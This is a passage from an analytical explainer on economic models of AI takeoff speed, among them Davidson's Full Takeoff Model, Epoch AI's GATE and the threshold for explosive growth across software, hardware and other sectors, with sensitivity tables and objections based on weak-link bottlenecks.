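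Now suppose AI does 40% of research tasks and thereby doubles the research done in both fields, which is within the CES limits given earlier. Automation elsewhere raises world output growth from 3% to 7%. Algorithmic efficiency and computation per dollar each grow by 62%, and spending grows by 26%. These rates sum to 150%, so effective compute rises 4.5-fold.

The next training run therefore uses 4.5 × 10³² operations. If the remaining tasks are spread evenly across the four orders of magnitude, the automation share rises from 20% to 33%. The world can also run more copies of AI on each automated task. Both changes increase research and output the following year, and the cycle repeats.

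If manufacturing lags research by more than a year, the chips that come into use this year reflect research from before AI doubled it, and computation per dollar grows by 31% instead of 62%. Effective compute then rises 3.3-fold and the automation share reaches 30%. The hardware gain still comes later, but a takeoff of only two or three years could be largely over by then.

### The central results

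In the model, with Davidson's best guesses for every input, crossing the gap of four orders of magnitude takes about 12 years without help from AI and about five years with it.

To allow for uncertainty, he ran 10,000 simulations with different inputs. The median takeoff was 2.9 years, and a tenth of simulations took under 0.8 years. This median is for a gap smaller than four orders of magnitude. The median gap in the simulations was 3.3, because he rejected combinations of inputs which implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research. The median takeoff is also shorter than the five-year best guess because in some simulations AI research is much easier to automate than other work. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a slightly slower median takeoff of 3.6 years, with full automation in 2045 instead of 2043.

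The simulations also show when the feedback becomes strong. The table gives the median doubling time of each quantity at different points before AI could automate all cognitive tasks.

| Years before full automation | Computation per dollar | Algorithmic efficiency | World output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 years | 2.9 years | 21 years |
| 5 | 2.7 years | 2.4 years | 8.4 years |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
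| 1 | 0.3 years | 0.2 years | 0.7 years |

Five years before the end, chips are improving only slightly faster than ten years before. Most of the acceleration comes in the last two or three years, when real delays would matter most. A chip factory takes two to five years to build, according to estimates in the *Takeoff speeds report*. If computation per dollar doubles every four months, several generations of chips would become obsolete before a new factory could open. New designs might keep up for a while, but only if existing factories could produce them without new equipment.

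Davidson thinks AI might reach full automation before weaker systems have had much effect on hardware. He also acknowledges that the model's growth rates for world output are almost certainly too high, because the model has no delay between developing AI and using it.

### What moves the results

Davidson and Epoch AI also tested the inputs one at a time, moving each from a cautious value to an aggressive one. The most important input for takeoff was the computation needed to train fully capable AI, followed by the size of the gap. The penalty for parallel research and the returns to software research came next. The other three inputs on Davidson's list were how much easier AI research is to automate than other work, how much human tasks slow down research, and how much extra thinking time can replace training.

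The returns to hardware research, the manufacturing lag and the growth of investment aren't among these seven, so varying them within Davidson's ranges had less effect. The hardware channel may still be important, because removing it entirely could change the results a lot even if varying each input within its range changes them little. Epoch AI also calls this sensitivity analysis superficial.

Several other comparisons give a rough idea of what each assumption contributes.

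| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Remove AI's help with software research, hardware research and production together | Best-guess takeoff lengthens from 5 to 12 years |
| Track the stock of chips separately from annual production | Takeoff slightly slower |
| Let spending on the largest run grow faster than in Biological Anchors | Full automation about 2 years earlier |
| Raise the returns to software research from 1.25 to 2.5 | Full automation about 3 years earlier, and takeoff faster |
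| Let AI make up for less training by thinking longer | Full automation about 5 years earlier |
| Lower the median training requirement from about 10³⁶ to 10³¹ operations | Median date moves from 2043 to 2034, median takeoff from 2.9 to 1.7 years |

The seven-year difference in the first row is the best available measure of feedback in this model, but it combines three channels. Isolating the contribution of hardware research would require a run in which AI helps with everything except hardware. The ranking suggests that software returns matter more than hardware returns for a takeoff of a few years, which fits the delays described above.

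Spending can matter a lot when the gap is small. In a simpler calculation with no AI automation, Davidson found that human investment would close a gap of four orders of magnitude in about eight years, but a gap of two orders of magnitude in two or three years. Developers can cover much of a small gap by giving one training run a larger share of existing chips. If they have already raised that share as far as they can before AI can do 20% of tasks, takeoff will be slower.

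For a given training requirement, a larger gap makes takeoff longer but full automation earlier, because AI can do 20% of tasks sooner and the feedback channels have more time to work. With a very small gap, AI does little to speed up progress until it can do nearly everything. The extra channels' effect on the date of full automation therefore depends heavily on the size of the gap, which is the least certain part of the model.

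### Limitations and objections

The evidence for the task thresholds is weak. Davidson considered how much language models had improved between GPT-2 and GPT-3 and guessed that two more improvements of that size would cross the gap, which implies about five orders of magnitude. The relationship between brain size and intelligence in people and animals suggested about two, but this comparison doesn't account for early AI being far better at some tasks than others. He settled on four orders of magnitude and considered anything from one to eight plausible.

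The thresholds between 20% and 100% have even less support. The *Takeoff speeds report* calls its method for filling them in "pretty hacky" and acknowledges that measures such as the share of automatable tasks risk being artefacts of the growth model. Weighting tasks by their value in 2020 is another weakness, because people will move to different tasks as AI takes over the old ones.

The investment response is sudden and starts at an arbitrary threshold. Davidson lists this as a limitation, because the model doesn't represent anyone's incentive to invest. Investors who expand in steps, as described earlier, would respond sooner and more gradually, and they could stop, which the wake-up doesn't allow. Annual spending on hardware research, though, grows faster after the wake-up but never jumps, and the *Takeoff speeds report* suggests that this makes hardware progress too slow.

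It is also unclear which research should count as hardware research. The *Takeoff speeds report* counts research across the whole semiconductor industry, about $80 billion a year. Research specifically on AI chips was only a few billion dollars, which leaves much more room for rapid growth, while research on computing and electronics as a whole was roughly $400 billion. The narrow measure suits the next few years, when designers can still adapt existing technology to AI, and the broad one suits later decades, when progress may depend on entirely new kinds of hardware. The report concludes that its middle figure may underestimate hardware progress at first and overestimate it later.

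Other omissions mostly make takeoff too fast. The model assumes that AI is deployed without delay and that displaced workers move to new tasks at once, and it leaves out the work of collecting data and building training environments. Davidson expects AI research and chip production to have shorter deployment delays than businesses that serve the public, because they face less regulation and fewer wary customers. The model also assumes that capabilities improve smoothly, but he puts the chance of a large jump around the human level at about 6%. In his own forecast, he added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year and otherwise made takeoff about 30% longer.

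The starting values are also old. They date from 2022, when the largest published training run had used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations and annual investment in AI was in the tens of billions of dollars. Spending has since grown far higher. The simulation with a median training requirement of 10³¹ operations doesn't correct for this, because it changed only the requirement and kept the 2022 data on spending and chips.

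## How does GATE link the economy to AI progress?

GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), which Epoch AI released in March 2025, is an integrated assessment model. Models of this type, best known from climate economics, join a model of a technology to a model of the economy so that each affects the other. GATE calculates how much it would be worth investing now, given everything AI will later produce, whereas in the Full Takeoff Model investment speeds up once AI crosses a threshold that Davidson chose.

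*GATE* (2025) divides the model into three parts. The compute part turns investment into effective compute. The automation part uses effective compute to determine the share of tasks AI can do and the number of AI workers to do them. The macroeconomic part combines AI workers, human workers and capital to produce world output, some of which is reinvested in AI.

### An investor who knows the future

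A single imaginary decision-maker, whom economists call a social planner, runs GATE's world economy. Each year the planner divides output five ways:

$$Y = \text{consumption} + I_K + I_Q + R_H + R_S$$

I_K is investment in ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. I_Q is spending on chips, chip factories and data centres, and R_H and R_S are spending on hardware and software research. The planner also splits the world's compute between training AI and running it.

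The best plan gives a typical household the most lifetime satisfaction from consumption. The household discounts the future at 5% a year and values an extra dollar less as it gets richer. The model finds this plan by adjusting the choices for every year together until it can't improve the result.

By default, the planner knows exactly how much compute each task will require and that AI will eventually do every task. This foresight removes a delay from the economic channel, because the planner can start spending as soon as the future payoff justifies it, whereas a company that relies on its revenue can expand only after its AI has earned some. Automation later raises output, which leaves more to invest in the next round.

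### What the money buys

Spending on research improves computation per dollar, H, and algorithmic efficiency, S:

$$\frac{1}{H}\frac{dH}{dt} = \theta_H R_H^{\lambda_H} H^{-\phi_H}\Lambda_H, \qquad \frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = \theta_S R_S^{\lambda_S} S^{-\phi_S}\Lambda_S$$

This is the research equation from the first section, with φ in place of β and an extra term, Λ, for physical limits. For hardware,

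$$\Lambda_H = \frac{\log H_{max} - \log H}{\log H_{max} - \log H_0}$$

where H₀ is the starting value. Λ falls from 1 to 0 as the technology approaches its limit. The default limits allow chips to improve 100,000-fold from their 2025 level and algorithms 10,000-fold. Once chips have improved about 300-fold, half the distance on a logarithmic scale, Λ halves the pace of hardware progress.

In GATE, the research input is money, and a dollar buys the same research effort however cheap AI labour has become. AI therefore speeds up research only by enlarging the economy that pays for it. Extra spending also has a weak effect on progress, because λ is 0.14 for both technologies. Doubling the pace of progress takes about 140 times as much spending, which for software means going from $5 billion a year to about $700 billion.

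Epoch AI got the value of 0.14 by lowering an estimate of 0.4 for researchers' labour, because part of any extra spending goes into higher prices. Its documentation gives the returns to research, r (the ratio of λ to φ), as 5.2 for hardware and 1.25 for software. The exponents in the *GATE* paper imply about 1.8 and 0.44, because the paper uses 0.14 for λ but calculates φ from the original 0.4. The two sources therefore differ on whether r exceeds 1 for software.

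The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, praised it for applying hardware improvements only to new chips, as the Full Takeoff Model does. Old chips wear out or become obsolete at a rate of 30% a year.

Buying many chips at once costs more per chip. If q is what the new hardware would cost at normal prices and Q is the existing stock of compute, the planner pays

$$I_Q = \frac{Q}{\chi a H}\left[\left(1+\frac{a\,qH}{Q}\right)^{\chi}-1\right]$$

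The parameter a, two years by default, reflects how long a chip factory takes to start production. The exponent χ sets how steeply costs rise. Epoch AI sets χ to 4 for compute, compared with 2 for ordinary capital, because the supply chain for AI chips is unusually hard to expand. The next table shows the price the planner pays as a multiple of the normal price.

| Compute added in a year, relative to the existing stock | χ = 3 | χ = 4 (default) | χ = 5 |
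|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.3 | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| 100% | 4.3 | 10 | 24 |
| 200% | 10 | 39 | 156 |

GATE uses these premiums in place of construction delays, so a planner willing to pay them can get a great deal of new compute within the year. The premium depends on growth in computing capacity, whether that growth comes from more chips or better ones. AI and robots don't lower the premium, so GATE includes the chip production channel only as part of general economic growth.

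### From compute to automated tasks

GATE borrows its rule for automation from Davidson. AI can do 10% of the economy's tasks at the start, and the share rises in proportion to the logarithm of training compute:

$$f = 0.1 + 0.9\,\frac{\log_{10} C - (\log_{10} C_{full} - \Delta)}{\Delta}$$

C_full is the effective compute needed to automate every task. Its default value, 10³⁶·⁵ operations, is an estimate taken from Biological Anchors. Δ is the number of orders of magnitude of effective compute between automating the first new tasks and automating the last, about 5.9 by default. Over that range, f rises from 10% to 100%, gaining about 15 percentage points with each tenfold increase in C. Outside the range, f is constant.

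C also accounts for AI using more compute per task when it runs. A hundredfold increase in this compute can replace a tenfold increase in training compute, up to a limit. At that limit, C is about 300 times the compute of the largest training run.

The planner therefore needs a training run of only about 10²⁸ operations to begin automating new tasks. The largest run at the start used 5 × 10²⁵, but Epoch AI estimates that the hardware available for AI worldwide could perform about 10²⁸ operations a year. The planner could get most of the way to the required size in a year, without buying more chips, by using all of this hardware for one training run. No company could have done this in 2025, and the planner's ability to do it helps explain why growth accelerates so early in the default results.

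Running the AI also takes compute. Matching one human worker for a year takes 10¹⁵ operations on the easiest tasks and 10²⁴ on the hardest. With 10²⁸ operations a year, the world could run ten trillion AI workers on the easiest tasks but only 10,000 on the hardest.

### From tasks to output

GATE combines the work done on all tasks into a single quantity of labour, N, which produces output together with ordinary capital, K:

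$$N = \left(\int_0^1 n_i^{\rho}\,di\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad Y = A\,N^{0.65}K^{0.35}$$

Here n_i is the number of human and AI workers on task i. A stands for all other technology, which GATE holds constant. The default ρ is −0.65, so tasks that only people can do hold back the whole economy, as in the Full Takeoff Model.

The following table uses these equations to show how many times larger output is than with no automation, if AI labour on the automated tasks is unlimited and no capital is added.

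| Share of tasks automated | Default ρ, workers change tasks freely | Default ρ, workers can't change tasks | ρ = −5, workers change tasks freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 3.1 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 70% | 7.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| 90% | 45 | 10 | 6.0 |

At the default settings, going from 10% to 30% automation raises output by about half. If that took two years, the economy would grow by 23% a year, even with only enough investment in ordinary capital to replace what wears out.

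### Default results

According to the announcement accompanying Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), investment in compute could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level at the time. In the model, the world economy grows during automation at 2 to 20 times its recent average of about 3% a year. Even with modest returns to research, it accumulates enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades.

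*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) describes a more dramatic start to the default simulation, in which the planner spends $25 trillion on AI in 2025 and the world economy grows by 23% in 2027. Growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year, the usual definition of explosive growth, requires automating 50–70% of tasks.

The hosts of *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about the paper, reacted to the 23% figure with disbelief. Potlogea and Ho also think it is extremely unlikely to come true. They treat GATE as a guide to how the parts of the economy interact, and Epoch AI likewise says the model's output is not Epoch's forecast.

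### What changes the results

According to Epoch AI, the most influential settings are the compute required for full automation, the size of the gap, and the returns to hardware and software research. Epoch doesn't include adjustment costs, but they probably have a considerable effect on the first few years, since raising χ from 3 to 5 makes a doubling of compute nearly six times as expensive (see the table of chip prices).

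Making tasks harder to substitute for one another had less effect than Potlogea and Ho expected. Even much stronger bottlenecks usually failed to prevent a large acceleration in the first five simulated years. They also tested three optional features that make the model less optimistic:

- **Research spillovers.** The planner underestimates the effect of research spending by a factor of ten, much as a company ignores benefits that go to its competitors.
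- **Investor uncertainty.** The planner sees a 50% chance that AI will never do more than 30% of tasks, and learns the truth only when AI passes that level.
- **Immobile workers.** People whose tasks AI takes over can't move to other tasks.

Research spillovers alone barely changed investment in 2025, because they leave the planner's reasons for buying chips almost unchanged. Adding investor uncertainty reduced AI investment in 2025 from 24% of world output to about 15%. With all three features included, growth was 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, and it still became explosive around full automation.

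GATE is only a limited test of how uncertainty affects investment, because the most optimistic possibility that investors consider is always the true one. The model can therefore simulate cautious investors delaying AI progress, but not a boom that ends when AI stops improving.

### Why GATE invests so much more than real investors

Epoch AI's own estimate of actual spending on compute in 2024 was about $200 billion, so the planner's $25 trillion is 125 times as much. Including uncertainty and research spillovers lowers the planner's figure to around $16 trillion, which is still 80 times as much. According to Potlogea and Ho, the main reason is the value of the work AI could take over. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would give AI much of that work, so bringing full automation forward even slightly can justify very large spending.

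Potlogea and Ho are less sure why real investors don't behave this way. AI companies capture only part of the benefit, but the small effect of research spillovers suggests this isn't the whole explanation. Investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes on AI profits, and they don't know what it will cost to automate physical work. Potlogea and Ho also mention psychological causes, such as a tendency to assume the future will resemble the past. Epoch AI points to a flaw in the model itself, because it lets AI without a body replace human workers in every task, while real AI would often need robots.

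Potlogea and Ho conclude that the world may be investing too little in AI, but accept that GATE could be wrong in ways that investors can see. I think this second possibility deserves more weight than they give it. Real investors can't pool the world's chips for one training run, have no guarantee that full automation will work, and must wait for factories, robots and customers. A rational investor would therefore spend far less than GATE's planner, even if GATE's estimate of AI's eventual value were correct.

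With GATE's default settings and a starting stock of 10²⁸ operations a year, spending $25 trillion on chips instead of $200 billion adds only about four times as much compute in the first year, because most of the extra money goes on higher prices. Repeating the same proportional expansion a year later would cost nearly five times as much, slightly more than world output in 2025. Extra funding can therefore speed up AI in GATE, but far less than proportionally. Epoch AI (2026), reviewing its work of the previous year, still listed calibrating the model with real-world data as future work.

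### Broad automation or automated AI research?

In GATE, AI transforms the economy by doing ordinary work. Two of the model's contributors, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, defend that emphasis in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They argue against the view that AI will affect the economy mainly by automating research, which they attribute to industry leaders such as Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

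*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* summarises one of Erdil and Barnett's arguments, that research has contributed only about 20% of past growth in labour productivity. Besides reasoning, most of a researcher's work requires acting independently, handling images and other kinds of input, and keeping track of a long project. Erdil and Barnett also argue that AI with all these abilities could do most other jobs, which together are worth far more than research.

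The best reply is that this argument is about where most of the value will come from, while a timeline depends on what happens first. Even if AI became able to do every job on the same day, companies would automate some jobs faster than others. They would probably automate AI research early, since Davidson expects shorter deployment delays there.

AI research also employs very few people. GATE's default settings assume about 50,000 AI researchers and a world labour force of 3.6 billion. At 10²⁴ operations per worker per year, which is what the hardest tasks require, replacing the researchers would take 5 × 10²⁸ operations a year, or five times the world's AI compute at the start of the simulation. Replacing the whole labour force would take 360,000 times the starting compute. If the automated researchers then made software ten times as efficient, the same chips could run ten times as many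 AI workers in every other job, so research could determine when most of AI's value arrives even if it accounts for only a small share of that value.

The historical figure covers a period when people did the research and their numbers grew slowly. It is therefore little evidence of what would happen if research effort rose a hundredfold, and doesn't refute this reply.

GATE can't settle the dispute because it leaves out automated research, the mechanism that the other side considers most important. Some AI researchers told Epoch AI that the model was much too conservative for this reason. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that software in GATE could improve by several orders of magnitude in one year only if the whole economy grew at an absurd rate, such as 1,000%. This is because faster software research in the model requires more money, which has to come from output. GATE also holds all non-AI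 technology constant, so it shows that broad automation could produce explosive growth without automated research, but not which of the two would contribute more.

Erdil and Barnett have a stronger case for the years before AI can do a researcher's whole job. Systems that still fail at long research projects may already be able to do a lot of office work. Income from that work could pay for the chips that research experiments need. If experiments limit software progress, broad automation could lead to automated AI research sooner, as well as result from it.

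## Which channel adds most acceleration?

GATE leaves out automated research, and Davidson's published runs of the Full Takeoff Model don't separate hardware from the other channels, so neither shows which channel contributes most. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, divides the economy into four connected sectors: software research, hardware research, research on all other technology, and the production of goods and services. It combines the channels into a single condition for explosive growth, which it defines as growth whose rate keeps rising. This condition lets readers compare the effect of automating one more percentage point of chip research with that of one more percentage point in any other sector.

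### One condition for four sectors

Growth becomes explosive when

$$f_Y + r_S f_S + r_H f_H + \frac{r_A f_A}{1-\alpha} > 1$$

Each f is the automation share in one sector, with Y for goods and services, S for software research, H for hardware research and A for research on other technology. Each r is the returns to research in the corresponding field. α is the share of output that goes to the owners of capital, so 1 − α is labour's share.

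The terms can be derived by following one round of the loop. Suppose the world's effective compute, and with it the supply of AI labour, rises by 1%. If AI does a share f_S of the tasks in software research, research effort rises by f_S%, and algorithms become r_S × f_S% better once that extra effort has accumulated. Likewise, if AI does a share f_H of the tasks in hardware research, chips become r_H × f_H% better.

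The other two terms are the economic channel. More AI labour raises the amount of work done in producing goods by f_Y%. Output rises by less at first, because it also depends on machines and buildings. But people invest part of the extra output in more machines and buildings, and output eventually rises by the full f_Y%. If a constant share of output is spent on chips, the stock of chips also grows by f_Y%. Better general technology raises output directly by r_A × f_A%, and reinvestment enlarges this gain too, so the formula divides this term by labour's share.

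Better algorithms, better chips and more chips all increase effective compute. If together they increase it by more than 1%, each round of the loop is larger than the last and growth accelerates. Chip production has no term of its own, so robots that build chip factories count only as part of f_Y.

### The thresholds

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues set r at about 1 for software, 5 for hardware and 0.32 for general technology, and they set labour's share at 0.6. The last term is therefore (0.32/0.6) × f_A, or about 0.53 × f_A, and the thresholds can be found by division.

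| Sectors that AI automates | Sum at full automation | Automation share needed |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 7.5 | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 6 | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 5 | 20% |
| Software research only | 1 | About 100% |

Automating one percentage point of hardware research adds as much to the sum as automating five points of software research or goods production, or nine points of general research. By this measure, hardware research is by far the most powerful channel. Even fully automating general research would not be enough on its own, because the sum would reach only 0.53.

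The effect is still large below the threshold. Under the same formula, with a human workforce that grows at a constant rate, automating 5% of tasks in every sector would make effective compute grow about 1.5 times as fast, and automating 10% would make it grow 3.7 times as fast. These are long-run rates, reached after many rounds of the feedback loop.

### Full software automation, with 5% elsewhere

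The paper's main example combines complete automation of software research with 5% automation in the other three sectors.

| Sector | Calculation | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Software research | 1 × 100% | 1.00 |
| Hardware research | 5 × 5% | 0.25 |
| Goods and services | 1 × 5% | 0.05 |
| Other research | 0.53 × 5% | 0.03 |
| Total | | 1.33 |

In a simple simulation that Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calibrated to recent trends in AI progress, this combination leads to a singularity within six years, meaning the equations reach infinity by then. Software alone would give a sum of exactly 1, which produces steady exponential growth. Hardware research accounts for three quarters of the amount by which the combined sum exceeds 1, although AI does only a twentieth of that research.

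This matters for the AI Futures Model and METR's simpler model, which let AI speed up software but take the path of compute as fixed. If the returns to software research are close to 1, such models are near the boundary between a feedback loop that fades and one that accelerates, and a little automation elsewhere determines which one occurs. With software returns of 0.8, the sum in the example would be 1.13 with the other sectors and 0.8 without them. With software returns of 0.6, the sum would stay below 1 even with the other sectors.

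Equal automation in every sector gives slower results. According to the note to the paper's figure, the singularity comes after 16 years at 15% automation and after 9 years at 20%. (The paper's main text reverses the two dates, but more automation should bring the singularity forward.)

### Is the hardware value right?

Most of these results depend on the figure of 5 for hardware, which comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues. They measured the output of chip research by Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or grew by 35% a year. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing the research spending of chip makers and their equipment suppliers by the wages of skilled workers. That number rose about 18-fold between the early 1970s and 2014, or roughly 7% a year. Dividing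 the growth rate of output by the growth rate of researchers gives 5.

Chip research got harder, since it took 18 times as many people to keep up the same pace. But transistor counts doubled more than twenty times while research effort doubled just over four times, which is a very high return.

The calculation attributes all of the progress to one industry's research spending. Over the same decades, chip companies also built far more expensive factories, learned from making larger volumes, and used computers built with each generation of chips to design the next. If all of these inputs together grew by 14% a year, r would be 2.5. The calculation also measures progress by transistor counts, which aren't the same as computation per dollar. The *Takeoff speeds report* used the price of graphics processors instead and estimated r at 5.2, but it too counted only semiconductor research as the input,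 so its similar result could be too high for the same reason.

Past returns also came from decades when chips were far from physical limits. The *Takeoff speeds report* found lower returns for 2008 to 2018 than for the period before. GATE's default limit lets chips improve 100,000-fold from their 2025 level, which is less than 17 doublings and less than Moore's law has already delivered. The closer chips get to such a limit, the less another doubling of research can improve them, and eventually r must fall below 1. An r of 5 could hold for the first several doublings but be far too high for later ones. A new way of computing might extend the period of high returns, but transistor data can't show whether researchers would find one.

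A further difficulty is that AI would be doing the research. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, published by the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill start from an r of 5. They assume that human thinking makes up about 60% of the inputs to hardware research and the rest is physical, which lowers r to 3. They then double it to 6 because better hardware lets developers train a more capable model as well as run more copies of it. They lower it to 4 because the easiest improvements come first, then somewhat further because some experts think current chip technology is nearing its limits. Their final value is still well above 1.

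The doubling is the least certain of these steps, because it assumes that a more capable model does proportionally better chip research. Physical inputs may also matter more than a fixed 60% allows. In Bloom and colleagues' data, human research effort took about four decades to grow 18-fold. AI labour might grow that much in a few years while laboratories and test production lines wouldn't, and the data include no comparable imbalance.

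There is little direct evidence on what AI can contribute. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) reviews how engineers have shortened hardware development since the 1980s. Benchmarks from 2023 to 2026 show AI agents generating candidate designs, repairing and verifying them, and working across several design stages. They don't show that agents have produced working chips or made engineering teams more productive over the long term.

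The next table gives the automation share at which growth becomes explosive for different values of r for hardware, with the other values taken from Davidson, Halperin and colleagues.

| r for hardware | Hardware research only | Software and hardware research | All four sectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 17% | 13% |
| 4 | 25% | 20% | 15% |
| 3 | 33% | 25% | 18% |
| 2 | 50% | 33% | 22% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 28% |

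Cutting r from 5 to 2 more than doubles the threshold for hardware alone, but raises the threshold for all sectors only from 13% to 22%. Hardware's lead over the other channels is therefore less certain than the finding that several partly automated sectors can cross the threshold together.

### Could each loop sustain itself?

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill also estimate how likely each loop is to keep accelerating once AI does all of the work in it.

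| Loop or combination | Probability of sustained acceleration |
|---|---|
| Software | About 50% |
| Chip technology | About 65% |
| Chip production | About 80% |
| Software and chip technology | About 75% |
| All three | About 90% |

They call their note rough and leave out regulation and other human obstacles, so their overall estimates would be lower.

For software, the note lists several measured values of r, including 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming and 1.4 for image recognition. Davidson and the economist Thomas Houlden estimate r at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, allowing for gains in capability and a shortage of computing power for experiments. Since these values fall on both sides of 1, a probability near one half is reasonable.

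The case for chip production rests on a scaling argument rather than measured returns. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and chip factories, so doubling the inputs doubles the output. If robots also help improve robot technology at all, output more than doubles. Scarce raw materials would work against this, although innovation has more than made up for such scarcity in the past. In the condition above, complete automation of goods production likewise contributes exactly 1, so any improvement in technology takes the sum past the threshold.

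If the loops were independent, the chance that at least one of the first two sustains itself would be 83% instead of 75%, and the chance that at least one of the three does would be 97% instead of 90%. The 83% and 97% figures don't include cases where loops succeed only together. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect the loops to share some causes of failure. If extra computation doesn't produce much extra intelligence, both chip loops weaken, and if extra intelligence doesn't help much with research, all three do.

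The loops ranked as more likely to sustain themselves will probably start later. Chip production ranks highest but needs robots that can do all the physical work of building a factory, while software ranks lowest and needs only AI that can do research on a computer. So even if acceleration is very likely eventually, it may have little effect on forecasts for the next few years.

### Weak links

All the thresholds so far assume that AI's contribution to a sector depends on how many tasks it can do, not on how much AI labour there is. If AI does 20% of hardware research, doubling the supply of AI labour would then always add the same proportion to research effort. That is doubtful, because the people doing the other 80% would work no faster.

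*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives the most developed form of this objection. Jones also helped measure the returns to chip research and proposed the research equation. The paper treats tasks as weak links, meaning that every task is essential and the scarcest one limits total output. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can replace another. If σ is 1, unlimited output of one task would make total output unlimited, but if σ is below 1, the other tasks would still limit it.

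They then work out how much the economy would gain from doing some tasks infinitely well while everything else stayed the same. If those tasks account for a share s of total costs, output is multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

Software makes up about 2% of US output. Jones and Tonetti use one third of output for cognitive work, which is half of labour's share.

| σ | Infinitely productive software | Infinitely productive cognitive work |
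|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.007 times | 1.14 times |
| 0.5 | 1.02 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.75 | 1.06 times | 3.38 times |
| 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

At their preferred elasticity of substitution between tasks, 0.3, infinitely productive cognitive work would raise output by a little under a fifth. Even infinite productivity in 95% of all tasks would multiply output by only about 3.6.

Studies of how businesses substitute machines for workers nearly always find values of σ below 1, which is part of the evidence that σ is low. Jones and Tonetti treat those values as an upper limit, because firms substitute more easily when they can also automate new tasks. They also note that the share of income businesses pay for computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, even though the number of transistors on a chip has risen 50 million-fold since the 1970s. Computing became so cheap that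 businesses bought much more of it with a smaller share of total income, which is what one would expect if other tasks hold output back.

Jones and Tonetti's growth simulations include automation of both research and production. If machines continue to improve as they have across US business, growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be without acceleration. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% a year by 2030. If AI can also eventually do every task, income reaches infinity around 2060.

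The delay in this result comes from the tasks that people still do, not from pessimism about research. In the computer-industry simulation, each doubling of cumulative research produces about 3.3 doublings in the productivity of machines, which is close to the adjusted hardware values above. By the paper's count, machines did 33% of tasks in US business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, so the share left to people halved about every 40 years. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth can't accelerate much until AI has removed the vast majority of weak links.

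The historical counts are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti got them by querying ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, and call this measurement heroic. Their counts imply that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers across US business. If the true rate of automation was half the rate in their counts, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

History may also be a poor guide to how soon AI takes over the remaining tasks. In Jones's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post about Jones's work. The blogger expects at least 30% because he thinks automation will happen earlier than Jones allows.

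### How fast must automation spread?

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues reply that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if task automation advances fast enough. A numerical example shows how fast it must advance.

Suppose hardware research has four human workers for every AI worker, and AI does 20% of the tasks. Each task then gets the same amount of labour, and 1% more AI labour raises total research by 0.2%. With r at 5, the hardware loop has a strength of 5 × 0.2, exactly at the threshold. Now let AI labour grow while the human workforce stays the same. In the usual equations for complementary tasks, AI's contribution c, which starts at 0.2, follows

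$$\frac{c}{1-c} = \left(\frac{f}{1-f}\right)^{1/\sigma}\left(\frac{X}{L}\right)^{-(1-\sigma)/\sigma}$$

where X is AI labour and L is human labour. More AI labour lowers c, and a larger automation share raises it.

| AI labour compared with the start | Loop strength if AI still does 20% of tasks (σ = 0.5) | Automation share that keeps the strength at 1 (σ = 0.5) | Same, with σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
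| 1 times | 1.0 | 20% | 20% |
| 10 times | 0.12 | 44% | 56% |
| 100 times | 0.012 | 71% | 86% |
| 1,000 times | 0.001 | 89% | 97% |

When tasks complement each other, a fixed threshold of 20% is misleading because crossing it once doesn't keep the loop going. If automation stops at 20%, the loop loses nearly 90% of its strength by the time AI labour has grown tenfold. The threshold applies to AI's contribution, which falls unless AI keeps taking over more tasks.

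If AI labour quadruples every year and σ is 0.5, the share of tasks left to people must eventually halve every year. The historical rate for US business was one halving in 40 years. For the whole economy to follow the thresholds, automation would therefore have to become about 40 times faster than that. This acceleration might well come sooner in AI research, where much of the work already happens on computers.

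*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) tests this for software research, with computing hardware and human labour held fixed. In its model, a software loop needs both efficiency returns and capability returns to exceed 1. Efficiency returns measure how many times AI labour per chip doubles when cumulative research doubles. Capability returns measure how fast AI's spread to new tasks raises the limit that human-only tasks put on research. Both are needed because more copies of an AI don't help with tasks it can't do, and being able to do more tasks helps little if there are too few copies to do them.

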